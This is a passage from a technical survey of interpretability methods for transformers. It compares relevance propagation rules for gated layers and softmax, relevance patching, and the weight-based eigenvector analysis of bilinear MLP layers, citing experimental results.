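| Attention, gated layers and routing | – | – | 0.96 | – |

Every switch to sharing improved the score. Integrated gradients scored 1.23 and 4.05 on Llama 2. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the question test assumes the model relies only on the marked answer, so the Llama 2 results are the stronger evidence. On image transformers, sharing and freezing scored nearly the same, at 6.19 and 6.06, when both used a noise-reducing rule.

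The gain in gated layers is surprising, because equal shares had been no better than random in the deletion tests on LSTMs. The gates may explain the difference. In the "not good" cell, relevance exploded because the sigmoid gate was half open at a net input of zero. Llama 2's gates avoid this because they use $x\,\sigma(x)$, which is zero at zero. A softmax has the same problem as the sigmoid, and when Achtibat and colleagues passed relevance straight through it, the scores reached $10^{15}$.

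*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to sharing. The first is that the result depends on the order of multiplication. At (2, 3, 4), the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is 24. Computing it as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives the three inputs shares of 6, 6 and 12, while computing it as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6. The Shapley values are 8 each, which the rule for $N$ factors would return only if the network multiplied all three inputs at once.

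You et al. confirmed this on small attention networks without a softmax, which can do their multiplications in either order. The explanations for two networks with the same weights and identical outputs had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical explanations for both networks, but those explanations had a correlation of −0.37 with occlusion, so passing this test does not make a method faithful.

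Their second objection concerns the softmax. They compared freezing attention and sharing credit with occlusion on BERT. For SST, the correlation with occlusion was 0.52 for frozen attention and 0.22 for shared credit. For the longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Freezing helped most in the middle and late layers.

These results only partly contradict those of Achtibat and colleagues. On SST, sharing agreed less well with occlusion but did slightly better when You and colleagues removed words in order of relevance, with a gap of 0.83 between the curves against 0.79 for freezing. On IMDB, freezing did better, at 6.75 against 6.36. The two groups used different models, and occlusion measures the effect of removing one word at a time, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing many. Neither treatment is best for ranking words in every transformer.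 Each needs only one backward pass, so trying both and running a deletion test on the model in question takes little compute.

Both treatments may also leave out the encoding of word positions. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing rules for transformers ignore this encoding, so some relevance is lost before it reaches the input.

### Relevance patching

Relevance propagation can also score a model's components. Activation patching measures a component's effect by giving it the activation it would have on an altered prompt and rerunning the model. Attribution patching estimates the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. *RelP* replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from relevance propagation:

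$$\hat c(n) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big)^{\top}\rho\Big],$$

where $n(x)$ is the activation of component $n$ on prompt $x$. In a gated layer, the program halves the gradient of the product, which gives the two factors equal shares.

The test used 100 prompt pairs for indirect object identification. The table gives the correlation of each estimate with activation patching for the outputs of feed-forward and attention layers.

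| Model | Feed-forward, gradient | Feed-forward, RelP | Attention, gradient | Attention, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2, 0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2, 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |

Sharing did not cause the large improvement on GPT-2, because GPT-2 has no gated layers and RelP used an ordinary gradient through attention in every model. RelP's remaining changes were to freeze the divisor in normalisation and the factor $\Phi(x)$ in the activation function $x\,\Phi(x)$. Only Qwen2 and Gemma 2 have gated layers where credit is shared, and their results also include the frozen steps, so the table does not show how much the halving contributed.

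RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass. On subject-verb agreement in a small model, RelP produced circuits of learned features that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten integration steps.

### Bilinear layers

Freezing and sharing both explain one input at a time, because the factors change with the input. In a bilinear layer, the products can be read from the weights. It is a gated layer without the nonlinear function, and computes

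$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx).$$

With $w_a$ and $v_a$ for the $a$-th rows of $W$ and $V$, the $a$-th element is $(w_a^{\top}x)(v_a^{\top}x) = x^{\top}w_av_a^{\top}x$. Any output of interest, such as the logit for a class, is a weighted sum of these elements with some weights $u_a$, so

$$\sum_a u_a\,g(x)_a = x^{\top}Qx, \qquad Q = \sum_a u_a\,w_av_a^{\top}.$$

Since $x_ix_j$ and $x_jx_i$ are the same, one can average $Q$ with its mirror image to make it symmetric. Each output then has one matrix that holds for every input, and multiplying out gives

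$$x^{\top}Qx = \sum_i q_{ii}\,x_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} 2q_{ij}\,x_ix_j .$$

With a zero baseline, the first sum contains the separate effects and the second contains the interactions, none of which involves more than two inputs. The terms are the exact Harsanyi dividends, obtained without sampling. The mixed second derivative is $2q_{ij}$ everywhere, so the choice of point or path that complicated Integrated Hessians doesn't matter here. If the layer has biases, its output also includes a linear part and a constant, the same kinds of cross-term that CD separates in a gate.

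A matrix for hundreds of inputs is still hard to read. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, which appeared at ICLR 2025, simplify it by finding its eigenvectors $e_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

$$x^{\top}Qx = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(e_k^{\top}x)^2 .$$

Each term depends on how well the input matches one pattern, and the patterns do not interact. For $x_1x_2$, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the patterns are the sum and the difference of the two inputs, each divided by $\sqrt2$. At (2, 3), the terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which sum to 6. If $x_2$ is zero, the terms cancel. The interaction is now inside the squares, so a single eigenvector does not show which inputs affect the output only in combination.

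### What the eigenvectors show

Pearce and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer on MNIST. Only a few eigenvalues per digit were large, and keeping only a handful of the strongest eigenvectors for each digit preserved nearly all the accuracy. The two strongest positive eigenvectors for "5" detected its top stroke in different positions. The strongest eigenvectors were similar between training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

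In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors focused on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the network, Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design a mask that made it misclassify digits. This confirms that the patterns in the eigenvectors affect the network's behaviour.

Another test used a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The challenge network labelled an image "true" if it resembled a certain picture of a "1" or the negative of that picture. A bilinear network trained on the same task had one eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue, and it showed the target picture. This single term was enough because the squared match is large for both the picture and its negative. Pearce and colleagues could not analyse the original challenge network because it was not bilinear.

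For language, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on simple stories and examined a learned feature that is active on words like "not" and makes a positive next word more likely. The feature's matrix showed strong interactions between features for negation and features that favour negative words, while neither kind had much effect by itself. The two largest eigenvalues by magnitude were 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair of a plain product. These two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. This description of negation comes from the weights, whereas the CD interaction score for "not good" depends on one sentence. They say they picked this example because it was clear.

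More generally, two eigenvectors predicted most learned features with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. This result depends on how the features are learned. In one model, training the feature extractor 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, though its reconstruction error barely changed. Analyzing a language model therefore still requires data to define the inputs and outputs, even though the interactions between them come from the weights.

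### Accuracy and depth

Bilinear layers reduce accuracy only slightly in these experiments. The table gives the loss (lower is better) of six-layer language models with three kinds of gated layer. Llama 2 uses SwiGLU, and ReGLU uses a ReLU in the gate.

| Training budget | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

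The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data, but bilinear layers run faster, which offset the extra data they needed. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinearity from its gates while training it on 400 million tokens. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy with the nonlinearity kept. None of these models is close in size to the leading language models, so it remains unknown how much worse bilinear layers would perform at that scale.

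Depth is a greater obstacle because each bilinear layer can double the number of inputs that interact. If the first layer computes $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$, the second can multiply these together. A stack of $L$ layers can therefore contain interactions of up to $2^L$ inputs, which is 4 for two layers and 64 for six. With 512 inputs, describing one output takes a matrix of about 262,000 entries for a single layer and an array of about 69 billion entries for two.

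*Bilinear Decomposition*, a web page by one of the paper's authors, says that the approach works only for shallow models, because the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. The language experiments avoid this problem by analysing one layer at a time. They also leave out attention, because its softmax is not a polynomial.

*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes later attempts to treat a stack of bilinear layers as a single tensor network, which represents one enormous array as many small ones. This preserves the layers' joint structure for analysis, though the mathematics is difficult. *TensorLens* (2026) covers standard transformers and writes attention, feed-forward layers and normalisation together as one linear operator. This operator depends on the input, so it must be recomputed for each text, whereas a bilinear layer's matrix is fixed.
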